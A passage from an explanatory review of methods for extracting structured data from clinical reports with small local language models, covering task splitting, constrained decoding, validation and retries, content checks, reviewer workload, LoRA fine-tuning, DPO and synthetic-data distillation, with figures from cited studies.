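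The 97.0% figure depends on review by doctors, who checked 289 records, about a quarter of the total. Automatic checks had flagged 107 of these records, of which 69 contained errors. The doctors also found errors in 7 of the other 182, which were chosen at random from the unflagged records. Kim and colleagues expect doctors to review only 8% to 9% of records in routine use.

Dennstädt, Fauser and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing a Resource-Light and Low-Code Large Language Model System for Information Extraction*, split the task furthest. They defined 79 items for German mammography reports and asked the model a separate question about each, skipping those that didn't apply. The software calculated the probability of each permitted answer and chose the most likely one, so the model couldn't answer in the wrong format.

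Five local models with 14 to 22 billion parameters scored between 59.2% and 72.9% with standard prompt wording. When the researchers rewrote the prompts to explain each question clearly, the best model's score rose from 72.9% to 85.3%. The 61 reports had about 25 applicable items each, so even at 85.3%, only about 2% of reports would have every item right if errors were independent.

Dennstädt and colleagues didn't test one prompt covering all the items, so their results don't show whether splitting helped. Splitting did give each answer its own probability. The best model gave 44% of its answers a probability above 99.9%, and 94.5% of those answers were correct. A hospital could send the answers with lower probabilities to a person.

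### Letting a program do part of the work

Some steps don't need a language model. Gowda (2026), in *Decompose, Don't Expand*, tested this idea in a program for editing 3D scenes. For a request such as "move the red chair up one metre", the original version used a model to identify the object, choose the operation and fill in the distance. In the new version, ordinary code identifies the object and the operation whenever the request is unambiguous, and the model mainly fills in the values.

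Gowda ran nine models on 88 test requests. The table shows the share that the smallest and one of the largest got right.

| Part of the task | Qwen2.5-Coder, 0.5 billion: model alone | With the program | Claude Fable 5.1: model alone | With the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the operation | 9% | 86% | 100% | 86% |
| Identify the object | 5% | 91% | 68% | 91% |
| Fill in the values | 68% | 86% | 95% | 91% |
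| Handle several operations | 0% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Name an unlabelled object | 67% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| All requests | 27% | 85% | 89% | 90% |

On its own, the smallest model produced no readable operation in 51 of the 88 cases. With the program's help, all its outputs were readable, though 13 were wrong. Its failures had come mostly from having to compose a whole command, the same kind of difficulty small models have with tool calls.

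The program lowered the strongest model's score for choosing operations from 100% to 86%. All nine models scored exactly 86% because the program made nearly all the choices and they shared its mistakes. A hospital that writes such rules for a weak model should test them again when it gets a stronger model.

No fixed rule could label an unlabelled object, so that step still depended on the model. The program could find "the red chair" only because someone had already labelled the objects in the scene. In a hospital, a program can fill in a patient number or convert centimetres into a T code, but deciding whether "fullness beside the vein" means invasion is closer to labelling an object.

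Gowda tested his own system on only 9 to 22 requests for each part of the task. The result is good evidence that a program can prevent unreadable commands, but weak evidence of how much accuracy a clinical system would gain.

### Choosing a tool before writing its arguments

A tool call can be split into two steps in the same way. In the creatinine example, the model would first choose `lab_results` and then write the patient number and dates in a second request. Kadekodi, Jin and colleagues (2025) used this split in *AgentFlux* to find out which step was harder. They gave models 50 file-management tasks with 12 tools, and GPT-5 judged how many of the expected tool results each model obtained.

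| Chooses the tool | Writes the arguments | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5 | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | GPT-5 mini | 28.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | Qwen2.5 | 60.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 mini | 88.5% |

Qwen2.5's main problem was choosing the tool. Splitting the task doesn't seem to have helped, since the model scored 16.0% both with the split and when it wrote ordinary tool calls.

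The researchers trained Qwen2.5 to choose a tool and to fill in its arguments separately, with one small set of additional parameters for choosing a tool and another for each tool's arguments. This raised the score from 16% to 61.5%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 39% on the same tasks.

They also had the model choose an application first, such as the file system, and then gave it only that application's tools. This raised the untrained model's score from 10.4% to 16% when 30 tools were available. A hospital could similarly divide its tools into laboratory, medication and appointment groups.

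Each new tool requires training a new set of parameters for its arguments and retraining the part that chooses tools. Kadekodi and colleagues report that this automated process takes less than ten hours. A hospital might avoid this work by using a newer model. Without extra training, a quantised Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters scored 58.6% on the same tasks, but it took 10 to 20 times as long as models that answer without reasoning first.

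### What splitting costs

#### More calls

Each question usually requires another call to the model with the same text. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) compares asking about a whole set of papers with asking about each paper separately. Asking about the whole set took 1,690 calls. Asking about each paper took 17,576 calls, plus 1,690 to combine the answers, which is more than eleven times as many in total.

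Sending the note again with each question raises the bill for a hosted model. The 2,000-token note that costs 2.8 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about 33 cents, before any discount for repeated text, if the hospital asked twenty questions, sent the whole note each time and got 15-token answers.

On a local server, the main drawback of splitting a task is the added time. Dennstädt and colleagues' system took 41 to 108 seconds per report with the standard prompts, depending on the model. But splitting can save time if the answers become much shorter. In Gowda's test, splitting raised the smallest model's calls from 31 to 41 but cut a full run from 92 seconds to 11, because the average output fell from 1,385 tokens to 26.

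#### Lost context

A later step may lack information that an earlier one left out. In Bai and colleagues' pipeline, the second step uses the list of symptoms instead of the original note, so it can't recover a symptom that the first step missed. Passing the full note to every step would reduce this risk but make each call longer.

Some facts also make sense only together. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that simple splitting can't capture reasoning about how a disease changes over time. A model might identify a liver lesion in answer to one question and a lesion that has shrunk in answer to another, but the program still has to determine whether these are the same lesion.

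#### Cases that the plan doesn't cover

A fixed plan handles only the situations its designers thought of. The lung cancer plan includes a question about tumour size, but a report may give one measurement from before treatment and another from after. Jin and colleagues' rules require the most recent one. The rules also raise a tumour smaller than 5 cm to T3 if it has grown from one lobe of the lung into another. The three-question plan has no question about lobes, so it would miss this spread even if the model answered every question correctly.

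Rules that clean up answers can fail in the same way. Bai and colleagues' program deletes any line containing the word "explicitly", because the word often appeared when the model explained a guess. It would also delete a correct answer such as "cough, explicitly stated in the note". A hospital can reduce these failures by allowing "unclear" as an answer to every question and sending reports with that answer to a person.

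## Constraining and checking the output

Splitting a task makes each answer shorter, but a program still has to read the answers, and some will be invalid or wrong. Serving software can prevent most invalid output by blocking every token that would break the required format, but a valid answer can still contain a wrong value. Catching these errors takes separate checks, which also flag some correct answers, so people have to review the flagged answers.

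### How constrained decoding works

*Constrained decoding* changes the model's token probabilities before the software picks each token:

1. The software works out its position in the schema from the text so far.
2. It lists the tokens that could come next without breaking the schema.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
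5. It picks a token and starts again, until the answer is complete.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the rule as a formula. In plain terms:

new probability of an allowed token = old probability / Z

Z is the sum of the old probabilities of all the allowed tokens.

Suppose a registry wants the HER2 status of a breast cancer (whether the tumour makes too much of a certain protein), and the schema allows only "positive", "negative" or "unknown". The report calls the result equivocal. If each word is a single token, the probabilities might change like this:

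| Next word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| equivocal | 0.50 | 0 |
| positive | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| negative | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| unknown | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| all others | 0.10 | 0 |

Here Z is 0.24 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.40. With greedy decoding, the software picks "positive", a wrong value that nothing flags. Without the constraint, the model would have written "equivocal", and the registry's program would have rejected it as invalid.

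The result can be worse if the schema has no "unknown" option. Suppose another report doesn't mention HER2, and the model gives "unknown" a probability of 0.90, "negative" 0.06 and "positive" 0.03. If the schema allows only "negative" and "positive", Z is 0.09 and the probability of "negative" rises from 6% to 67%. The registry then records a test result that nobody reported. A low Z means the model gave most of its probability to output the schema forbids, so software that logged Z could flag both cases.

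#### Limits of the guarantee

The software checks only whether the next token fits the format, so it can allow a token that leads to a poor answer. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls this myopic. Suppose the permitted values are "positive", "negative" and "not stated", and the model is about to write "not amplified", which means negative. The software allows "not" because "not stated" starts with it, but then blocks "amplified", so the value recorded is "not stated". Permitted values that start with different words reduce this risk.

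Constrained decoding would prevent many of the syntax errors that Neveditsin and colleagues found in clinical notes. If the schema defines blood pressure as text, for example, the model can't write `128/68` without an opening quotation mark. But a text field allows any words, so a model can still repeat a phrase until it reaches the token limit and leave the JSON unfinished, unless each field has a maximum length.

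Support for schemas also varies between programs. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tested six constrained-decoding systems on about 10,000 real schemas and found gaps in what they could handle. A looser setting called "JSON mode" doesn't enforce particular fields. A hospital should therefore run a separate validator on every answer, even when it uses constrained decoding.

### Whether format constraints harm reasoning

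Several studies have found that models reason less well when they have to answer in JSON. Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding is the cause.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the dispute with tests on school mathematics and simple puzzles. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters solved 75% of the mathematics problems in free text, but only 49% when the prompt specified a JSON schema. In a puzzle about the last letters of names, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model answered before reasoning.

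They found no such loss on classification. JSON mode generally did about as well as free text or better, and it clearly helped Gemini 1.5 Flash choose among 49 possible diagnoses. Most clinical extraction resembles classification more than it resembles solving a mathematics problem.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied on behalf of .txt, a company that makes constrained-decoding software. One of the original JSON prompts included the words "must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or give a schema. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher with constraints than without on all three tasks (78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%). The criticism of the prompts is sound, but the gains are weak evidence that constraints help. The largest gain, 4 points on a 150-question test, is about six questions, and .txt has a commercial interest in the result. Castillo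 (2024) found the reply very compelling but still held that structured output can do harm, as the title *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* indicates.

#### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Later studies measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic. Asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three of the four hosted models they also tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format. The open-weight models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they answered freely first and put the answer into the format in a second step.

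Nguyen and colleagues found no harm from enforcement in ten open-weight models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, as long as the prompt and the required format stayed the same. They also give a proof. For a fixed prompt and a fixed piece of reasoning:

chance of the right answer with constraints = chance without them / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … )

Each token of the right answer has its own Z, and no Z can be greater than 1, so the chance of producing that answer can't fall. The proof assumes that the schema permits the right answer, but the schema without "unknown" doesn't. The proof also doesn't cover constraints that change the reasoning.

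Part of the disagreement comes from scoring. Lee and colleagues searched badly formatted answers for the right content, so making answers readable by enforcing a format did little to raise scores. Nguyen and colleagues counted an unreadable answer as wrong, which is closer to what happens in a registry that rejects invalid records. In their tests, the most consistent gains came from ruling out impossible answers, for example by requiring exactly four letters. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a further analysis that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

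#### Very small models

The strongest evidence that constraining the output does harm comes from models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) compared asking for JSON in the prompt with enforcing a schema.

| Test | Method | Valid outputs | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of short problem, three models | Prompt only | 61.5% | 19.7% |
| | Enforced schema | 100.0% | 11.0% |
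| Calendar requests, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Prompt only | 100.0% | 91.5% |
| | Enforced schema | 100.0% | 48.0% |

In the first test, only 12.0% of the prompt-only outputs were both usable and right, so enforcement lowered usable accuracy by just one percentage point. It had a larger effect on errors, raising the share of outputs that were valid but wrong from 49.5% to 88.9%.

In the calendar test, 102 of the 104 failures with the enforced schema had only a wrong duration. In one case, the request was for a 30-minute meeting and the model wrote 180 minutes, which a calendar program would accept. Blocking invalid tokens is unlikely to explain this result by itself, because the prompt-only outputs were already valid. The software may have imposed a field order or spacing that the model wouldn't otherwise have produced.

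Hospitals can most safely constrain a model's output when it is extracting short values that a report states outright, such as a tumour stage. If a question takes judgement, such as whether a drug caused a patient's colitis, the model should reason before answering. The schema can put a reasoning field before the answer, or the software can constrain only the final answer, as *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) proposes. Nguyen and colleagues found that this second method added fewer than 15 tokens per answer.

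### Validating and retrying

A program can also let the model write freely and ask again if the answer is invalid:

1. The program parses the answer and compares it with the schema.
2. If the answer is valid, the program passes it on to the content checks.
3. If not, the program tells the model what was wrong and requests a new answer.
4. After two or three failures, it sends the report to a person.

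Retries aren't independent of earlier attempts. With greedy decoding, an unchanged prompt generally produces the same answer, and adding the failed answer to the prompt can make the model more likely to repeat it. So if 20% of answers are invalid, we can't assume that three attempts would leave only 0.8% of reports (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) without a valid answer, as they would if attempts were independent.

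#### Why models repeat a failed call

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how a failed tool call affects a model's next call. The study tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with twelve tools. The harness recorded a failed tool call and its error message, as most harnesses do. Among four possible next calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards.

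To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note that the call had been recorded. The models still became much more likely to repeat the failed call, and the wording of the call alone accounted for 83% of the effect. Making the error message shorter or more detailed changed almost nothing. The models were mostly copying text already in the prompt.

Replacing the failed call with a short description, such as "attempt 1 failed: create_event, an argument was badly formatted", removed 76% of the effect. Gumaan then ran the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 24 tasks under six versions of the harness.

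| What the harness did after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error | 42% | 31% |
| Also told the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| Replaced the call with a description | 33% | 16% |
| Deleted the call and the error | 33% | 80% |
| Kept the call but blocked the model from writing it again | 42% | 8% |
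| Used both the description and the block | 33% | 7% |

Deleting the failed call led to the most repetition, because it restored the prompt that had produced the call. Blocking the call, a form of constrained decoding that forbids one string, nearly stopped the repetition, but the model solved no more tasks, so it still couldn't find the right call. Instructing the model not to repeat calls helped it solve four more tasks, but had no clear effect on repetition.

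The effect was weaker in the larger models within each family, but Gumaan's data can't show what happens at 8 or 70 billion parameters. Capable models also repeat calls. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash made the same call at least twice in 30% to 45% of tasks on two test sets, but in 2% to 6% when it planned further ahead.

#### Valid calls that don't help

Describing tools more formally can reduce invalid calls without making an agent more useful. In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) gave a 0.5-billion-parameter model the same tool information either in prose or as schemas. With schemas, invalid calls fell from 5.39 to 3.72 per run, while valid calls that didn't advance the task rose from 0.93 to 3.03. Adding detailed error messages to the schemas changed neither figure. The model completed no task in any version, so the study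 can't show whether schemas would help an agent that sometimes succeeds.

A run that ends without an error may have achieved nothing. In the database agent study, Bozoğlan and colleagues counted 2,204 runs that ended because the model stopped by itself. The software recorded these runs as successes, but 1,405 of them left the question unanswered. A hospital's harness should check for the required result, such as a new order in the patient's record, before it reports success.

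### Checking the content

#### Matching a quotation to the note

A program can prompt the model to quote the passage that supports each value, then search the note for that quote. This catches invented evidence but not misread passages. For example, the search would find the quote "rectal bleeding" in a note that says "denies rectal bleeding".

Hooman, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *VERGE*, built a system that checks both the quotation and its meaning. It looks for six warning signs of bowel cancer, and for a family history of the disease, in the notes of adults under 50 at a Dallas health system:

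1. A model answers yes or no for each finding and quotes its evidence.
2. A program measures how closely the quotation matches the note.
3. A model then judges whether the passage supports the finding, is about this patient and describes a current problem.
4. For each "no", the program searches the note for evidence that the finding is present.
5. Answers that fail go back for correction, for up to five rounds, and then to a person.

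On 4,033 answers that a clinician had labelled, the checks raised precision from 0.764 to 0.849, and only 1.5% of answers, about 60, needed human review. The published scores imply that false findings fell from about 153 to 88, but that recall stayed near 0.70, so the system still missed about 210 true findings. The search in step 4 was meant to catch such misses, but on balance it recovered almost none.

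Checking longer texts requires a wider search. *VeriFact* (2025) uses open models to compare each statement in a generated document with the patient's whole record. If a statement isn't in the record, the model may have invented it or the clinician may be adding something new, so a person has to decide which.

#### Range and unit rules

Simple rules can catch some errors with very little computation. For example, a creatinine of 2.4 mg/dL equals 212 µmol/L, the unit many countries use. If a model copies "212" but labels it mg/dL, a rule that accepts only values from 0.2 to 30 mg/dL will flag it. The same rule would accept an invented value of 0.9 mg/dL, because that is a normal result.

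Checking a number's range after the model has written it works better than putting the range in the schema. If the schema forbids numbers above 30, the software may block the last digit of "212" and record 21, which is within the range.

#### Agreement between models

A hospital can run two models, or one model several times, and review the answers that differ. *From API to Action* tested this with four models on 67 clinical trials. The models agreed less than half the time on which part of the body a treatment targeted, yet experts found their answers highly accurate. Much of the disagreement was only in wording, so comparing codes from a fixed list would avoid many of these false alarms.

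Agreement between models can't reveal an error that every model makes. The study gives the example of a trial that combined invasive and non-invasive brain stimulation. Asking the same model a reworded question has the same weakness, as Hariprasad's tests of Gemma 2 showed.

#### Letting the model abstain

Besides allowing "unclear" as an answer, a hospital can withhold answers to which the model assigns a low probability. The hospital has to set the cut-off using its own labelled reports, because models can be overconfident, as in the mammography study by Dennstädt and colleagues. Constrained decoding can make overconfidence worse, because it rescales the probabilities and so raises those of the outputs the schema allows.

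### False alarms and review time

Checks that use a language model can raise as many false alarms as real ones. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that compares each claim in an answer with passages from European heart guidelines and corrects the claims that fail. The first drafts contained 284 confirmed hallucinations, and only 32 final answers still had a genuine error. But only 45% to 51% of the claims that the checker rejected were wrong. Because the correction step was automatic, these false alarms used extra computing time, but they would take up staff time in a hospital that sends every alarm to a clinician.

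Suppose a model processes 1,000 reports and gets 5% of them wrong. A check catches 80% of the errors but also flags 10% of the correct reports:

- wrong reports: 1,000 × 0.05 = 50
- errors caught: 50 × 0.80 = 40
- correct reports flagged: 950 × 0.10 = 95
- reports to review: 40 + 95 = 135
- errors left: 50 − 40 = 10

Fewer than a third of the flagged reports contain an error. The check cuts the error rate from 5% to 1% if the reviewers correct every error they are shown. If they overlook one in ten, 14 errors remain.

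The same check performs very differently on models of different accuracy:

| Reports the model gets wrong | Errors caught | False alarms | Reviews | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 107 | 2 |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 135 | 10 |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 240 | 40 |

With an accurate model, 99 of 107 reviews find nothing wrong, and reviewers who rarely see an error may start to approve reports without reading them closely.

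In *Using Large Language Models to Automate Data Extraction From Surgical Pathology Reports*, two reviewers answered twelve questions about each of 84 thyroid reports, averaging 2 minutes and 1.4 minutes per report. At a realistic two minutes each, reviewing 135 of 1,000 reports takes 4.5 hours, while reviewing all of them takes 33. At $80 an hour, the 135 reviews cost $360, or 36 cents for every report processed. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 2.8 cents for the example note in the cost comparison, so a model that requires fewer reviews can easily be worth a higher price.

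Reviewers should check the model's output against the original note as well as any existing database entry. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, about 7.5% of the routinely collected test data didn't match the values found by manual review, so some apparent model errors are mistakes in that data.

The hospital also has to sample reports that the check did not flag, or it won't know how many errors remain. In the example, 865 reports pass the check and 10 of them are wrong. A random sample of 100 of these reports has about a 29% chance of containing none of the errors, so a clean sample of that size is weak evidence that the check works. With a sample of 300, the chance falls to about 1%.

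## Adapting a small model by prompting and training

Checks catch errors only after a model makes them, and staff must then review the flagged answers. A hospital can also make the model better at one task by improving its prompt or training it on examples. In several studies, trained local models with 8 to 12 billion parameters matched GPT-4 or GPT-4o on narrow extraction tasks. The training often cost only a few dollars, far less than labelling reports and testing the trained model. But researchers have rarely tested a trained model at a second hospital.

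### Prompts that a model writes for itself

Writing a good prompt by hand takes time, and a prompt that works for one model may not suit another. Chuang and colleagues had local models write their own prompts for finding 19 kinds of item in dental notes, such as medications, smoking and the stage of gum disease. The method works as follows for each kind of item:

1. Staff supply a short description of the item and a set of sentences, some labelled as containing it.
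2. The model writes an instruction for finding the item.
3. The model checks that the instruction is clear, complete and specific about what to include and exclude, and rewrites it if it isn't.
4. A program tests the instruction on other labelled sentences. If F1 is below 0.8, the model tries again, for up to five rounds.
5. The model produces 20 instructions in this way, and the program keeps up to three of the best.

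For each sentence in a new note, the model first uses each prompt to decide whether the sentence contains the item. If more than half of the prompts give "yes", the model extracts the item with all of them and the program combines the results. Using several prompts makes the result depend less on luck, since the F1 score of Qwen2.5 7B ranged from 0.534 to 0.657 with a single self-written prompt.

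On 1,000 new notes, Qwen2.5 14B scored 0.780, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.620 and Mistral 7B scored 0.332. The grader accepted answers that only roughly matched the reference, which raised these scores. Adding descriptions and examples to the prompts produced most of the improvement between versions of the method, while showing the model its own errors added little. The study didn't compare the automatic prompts with ones written by a dentist, so it can't show whether the automatic ones are better.

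The 14-billion-parameter model took about seven hours to write the prompts. The researchers stopped the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 after more than two days because its prompts scored close to zero.

The scores from step 4 also helped predict which models would do best on the new notes. Their rank correlation with the final F1 scores was 0.82, compared with 0.64 for MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 0.57 for IFEval, the instruction-following test. Step 4 uses labels from 200 notes that dentists had annotated, so a hospital would need a small labelled set to choose a model this way, although Chuang and colleagues call the method "label-free".

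### How low-rank fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct answers in the training examples more probable. Adjusting every parameter takes a lot of memory because the training program stores several extra numbers for each one.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method called *low-rank adaptation*. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Much of a language model consists of matrices, or tables of numbers, by which it multiplies its input. LoRA replaces a matrix W₀ with:

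W = W₀ + (α / r) × B × A

If W₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, then B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns. The *rank*, r, is a small number such as 8 or 16, and α is a constant that sets the size of the correction. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins.

Chuang and colleagues used a rank of 16 on four matrices in each layer. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, this gives:

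| Matrix | Size | Original parameters | LoRA parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 |
| Key | 1,024 × 4,096 | 4,194,304 | 16 × (1,024 + 4,096) = 81,920 |
| Value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 4,194,304 | 81,920 |
| Output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 131,072 |

That is 425,984 new parameters per layer, or about 13.6 million over 32 layers, less than 0.2% of the model. At 2 bytes each, they fit in a 27 MB file, while the model takes 16 GB. A hospital can therefore keep one copy of the model and a small file, called an *adapter*, for each task. The software can also add the correction to the original matrices in advance, so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original. However, a merged model can't easily process different tasks in the same batch.

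Hu and colleagues used LoRA to reduce the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 GB. A later variant, QLoRA, saves more memory by storing the parameters that training leaves unchanged at 4 bits. Mansuri and colleagues estimated that training the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with QLoRA takes 15 to 20 GB, which would fit on a 24 GB workstation card. They used a 48 GB card and did not measure peak memory use.

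Training fewer parameters doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate. In *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Medical Text Summarization* (2026), training 4.7 million parameters of an older model, Flan-T5-Large, with LoRA took 25 hours. Training all 783 million took 71 hours and gave a slightly lower score for word overlap with reference summaries (40.7, against 43.5 with LoRA).

### Fine-tuning on a hundred reports

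In *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models*, Liu, Lian and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on four kinds of report. They also released their software, Strata, for other researchers. The table shows the percentage of reports for which every requested field was right. "Untrained" means a model not trained on these reports.

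| Reports (number tested) | Second human annotator | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | DeepSeek-R1 8B, untrained | Llama 3.1 8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast pathology (294) | 75.5 | 84.0 | 42.9 | 72.4 | 91.5 |
| Kidney pathology (72) | 83.3 | 80.6 | 75.0 | 66.7 | 87.5 |
| Prostate MRI (130) | 83.1 | 93.1 | 28.5 | 80.8 | 91.5 |
| Bone marrow pathology (218) | 85.8 | 86.7 | 76.6 | 7.3 | 89.4 |
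| Average | 81.9 | 86.1 | 55.8 | 56.8 | 90.0 |

The DeepSeek model, a small reasoning model built on Llama, had the highest average score of the untrained open-weight models. Training raised Llama's own average by 34 points, probably by teaching it the rules of each task more than how to read a report. The untrained models' scores varied too much between tasks for poor reading to be the only cause of their errors, and the bone marrow question had a long list of conditions that made a sample unusable.

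The researchers concluded that the trained model was "non-inferior" to the second annotator, a medical student, meaning they could statistically rule out that it was worse by more than a set margin. The margin ranged from 5.9 points for bone marrow reports to 13.5 for kidney reports.

The researchers scored both the model and the second annotator against the first annotator's labels. The training labels probably followed the first annotator's habits too, which would have given the model a chance to learn them that the second annotator didn't have. The result therefore doesn't show that the model reads reports better than people do. When the researchers reviewed disagreements between the annotators, they attributed 49% to human error, such as overlooking a lymph node sample in a long report, and 39% to ambiguous reports.

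The bone marrow score is also less impressive than it looks, because a program that always gave the most common pair of answers would have been right for 177 of the 218 reports (81%).

#### How many labels the method needs

Liu and colleagues report that the model matched the second annotator after training on 43 to 100 reports, depending on the type of report. Each training run on the full training sets took one to three hours on one GPU, which would have cost $0.80 to $2.40 to rent.

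Those report counts exclude the labelled reports used to choose settings and to test the model. For breast pathology, there were 293 reports for choosing settings and 294 for testing. A hospital can't safely omit the first group, because the results depend heavily on the *learning rate*, which determines how much each training step changes the parameters. Average accuracy was 89.3% at a learning rate of 0.0001, 80.3% at a tenth of that rate and 5.0% at ten times that rate.

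Training a single model on all four kinds of report lowered average accuracy to 85.5%, mainly because accuracy on kidney reports fell to 73.6%. Separate adapters are small enough that a hospital has little reason to combine them.

### When training makes a model worse

In the dental study, Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on the 200 labelled notes, after which F1 rose for four and fell for six. They then trained five of the better models further with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same input and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Here, the better answer was the dentists' label and the worse one was a mistake the fine-tuned model had made.

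| Model | Self-written prompts only | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 0.780 | 0.730 | 0.864 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.620 | 0.759 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.723 | 0.674 | 0.800 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.429 | 0.666 | 0.714 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.624 | 0.604 | 0.020 |

Fine-tuning made the models extract too much. It raised the recall of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 0.762 to 0.895 but lowered its precision from 0.798 to 0.616. The training data may have contributed, because a quarter of the training sentences contained the item in question, while such sentences can be far rarer in real notes. DPO then raised precision to 0.948 and lowered recall to 0.794, because it trained the model to reject its own false findings.

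DPO made Gemma 2 report far too few items. Its precision was 0.910, but its recall was 0.010, so it missed 99% of the items. DPO was run with the same settings for every model, and different settings might have prevented this. A hospital that checked only whether the reported items were correct would not have noticed the failure.

### Synthetic reports and synthetic labels

*Distillation* trains a small model on labels from a larger one, which can cost less than having people label the data. The larger model can also write the training reports. Mansuri and colleagues compared these two approaches by training Gemma 3 to label bleeding in head-scan reports as acute, subacute, chronic or mixed. They used either 2,000 real reports labelled by GPT-4o or 2,000 reports written by GPT-4o, each modelled on three real ones.

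Some models were trained to write their answers as JSON, and others were trained with a small added component, a *classification head*, that gave a probability for each category. The last column of the table shows the number of false alarms on 19 reports without bleeding.

| Model | Training reports | Answer | Macro-F1 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | JSON | 0.850 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 | Real | JSON | 0.845 | 0 |
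| Gemma 3 | Real | Classification head | 0.792 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 | None | Written answer | 0.667 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 | Synthetic | JSON | 0.645 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 | Synthetic | Classification head | 0.635 | 8 |

The source of the reports mattered more than the training method. Training Gemma 3 on synthetic reports did not improve its performance. The synthetic set also cost more to produce, $33 compared with $5.

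The researchers hypothesize that GPT-4o may have written too many typical reports and too few unusual ones. Their results don't clearly support this, because the models trained on synthetic reports did worse than the untrained model on the common categories, not the rare ones. But the test had only five subacute and six chronic cases, too few to settle the question.

A model trained on another model's labels also tends to reproduce the other model's mistakes. GPT-4o scored only 0.480 on chronic bleeding, which it confused with old strokes and the after-effects of surgery, and the best of the trained Gemma 3 models scored 0.462.

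To build both training sets, the researchers sent real reports to OpenAI after removing identifying details. The finished model keeps patient text in the hospital, but a hospital that can't send out any text, even for training, would need a local model to provide the labels.

#### A local teacher with real notes

Woo, Burkhart and colleagues (2025) used a local teacher model and got much better results in *Synthetic data distillation enables the extraction of clinical information at scale*. Their data, which they also call synthetic, paired real discharge summaries from a Boston hospital with synthetic questions and answers. Llama 3.1 70B read each summary and wrote questions about it, each with an answer, a supporting passage and an explanation. The researchers then trained smaller Llama models on about 634,000 of these questions.

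They tested the models on 100 other notes from the same hospital, with 23 questions based on the entry criteria for a drug trial. People had written the reference answers.

| Model size | Average balanced accuracy, untrained | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters (teacher) | 88.7% | – |
| 8 billion | 84.0% | 93.5% |
| 3 billion | 73.9% | 91.9% |
| 1 billion | 55.0% | 78.4% |

The 8-billion-parameter model did as well (94.2%) when trained on only the 100,000 questions that the teacher had rated hardest. Both trained versions scored higher than the teacher, as did the 3-billion-parameter model.

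The training had to include some questions that the note couldn't answer. On a separate set of unanswerable yes-or-no questions, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model correctly gave "not available" 27.7% of the time. This rose to 88.0% after full training, but fell to zero when the unanswerable questions were left out of the training. A hospital that trains a model only on reports containing a tumour stage may similarly teach it to make up a stage when the report doesn't give one.

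The two studies suggest that a model can safely write the labels more often than it can write the reports. The comparison is loose, because Woo and colleagues used far more examples and a different task. Mansuri and colleagues tested only one way of writing synthetic reports, and a method that produces more varied reports might work better.

### Learning from trial and error in FHIR records

Labels work well for training a model to extract a value, but an agent that searches a patient's record can reach the same answer in many ways. *Reinforcement learning* lets the model try a task several times and makes the successful attempts more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* describes training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 this way, using FHIR-AgentBench, a set of 2,931 questions from clinicians about real Boston records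 in FHIR format.

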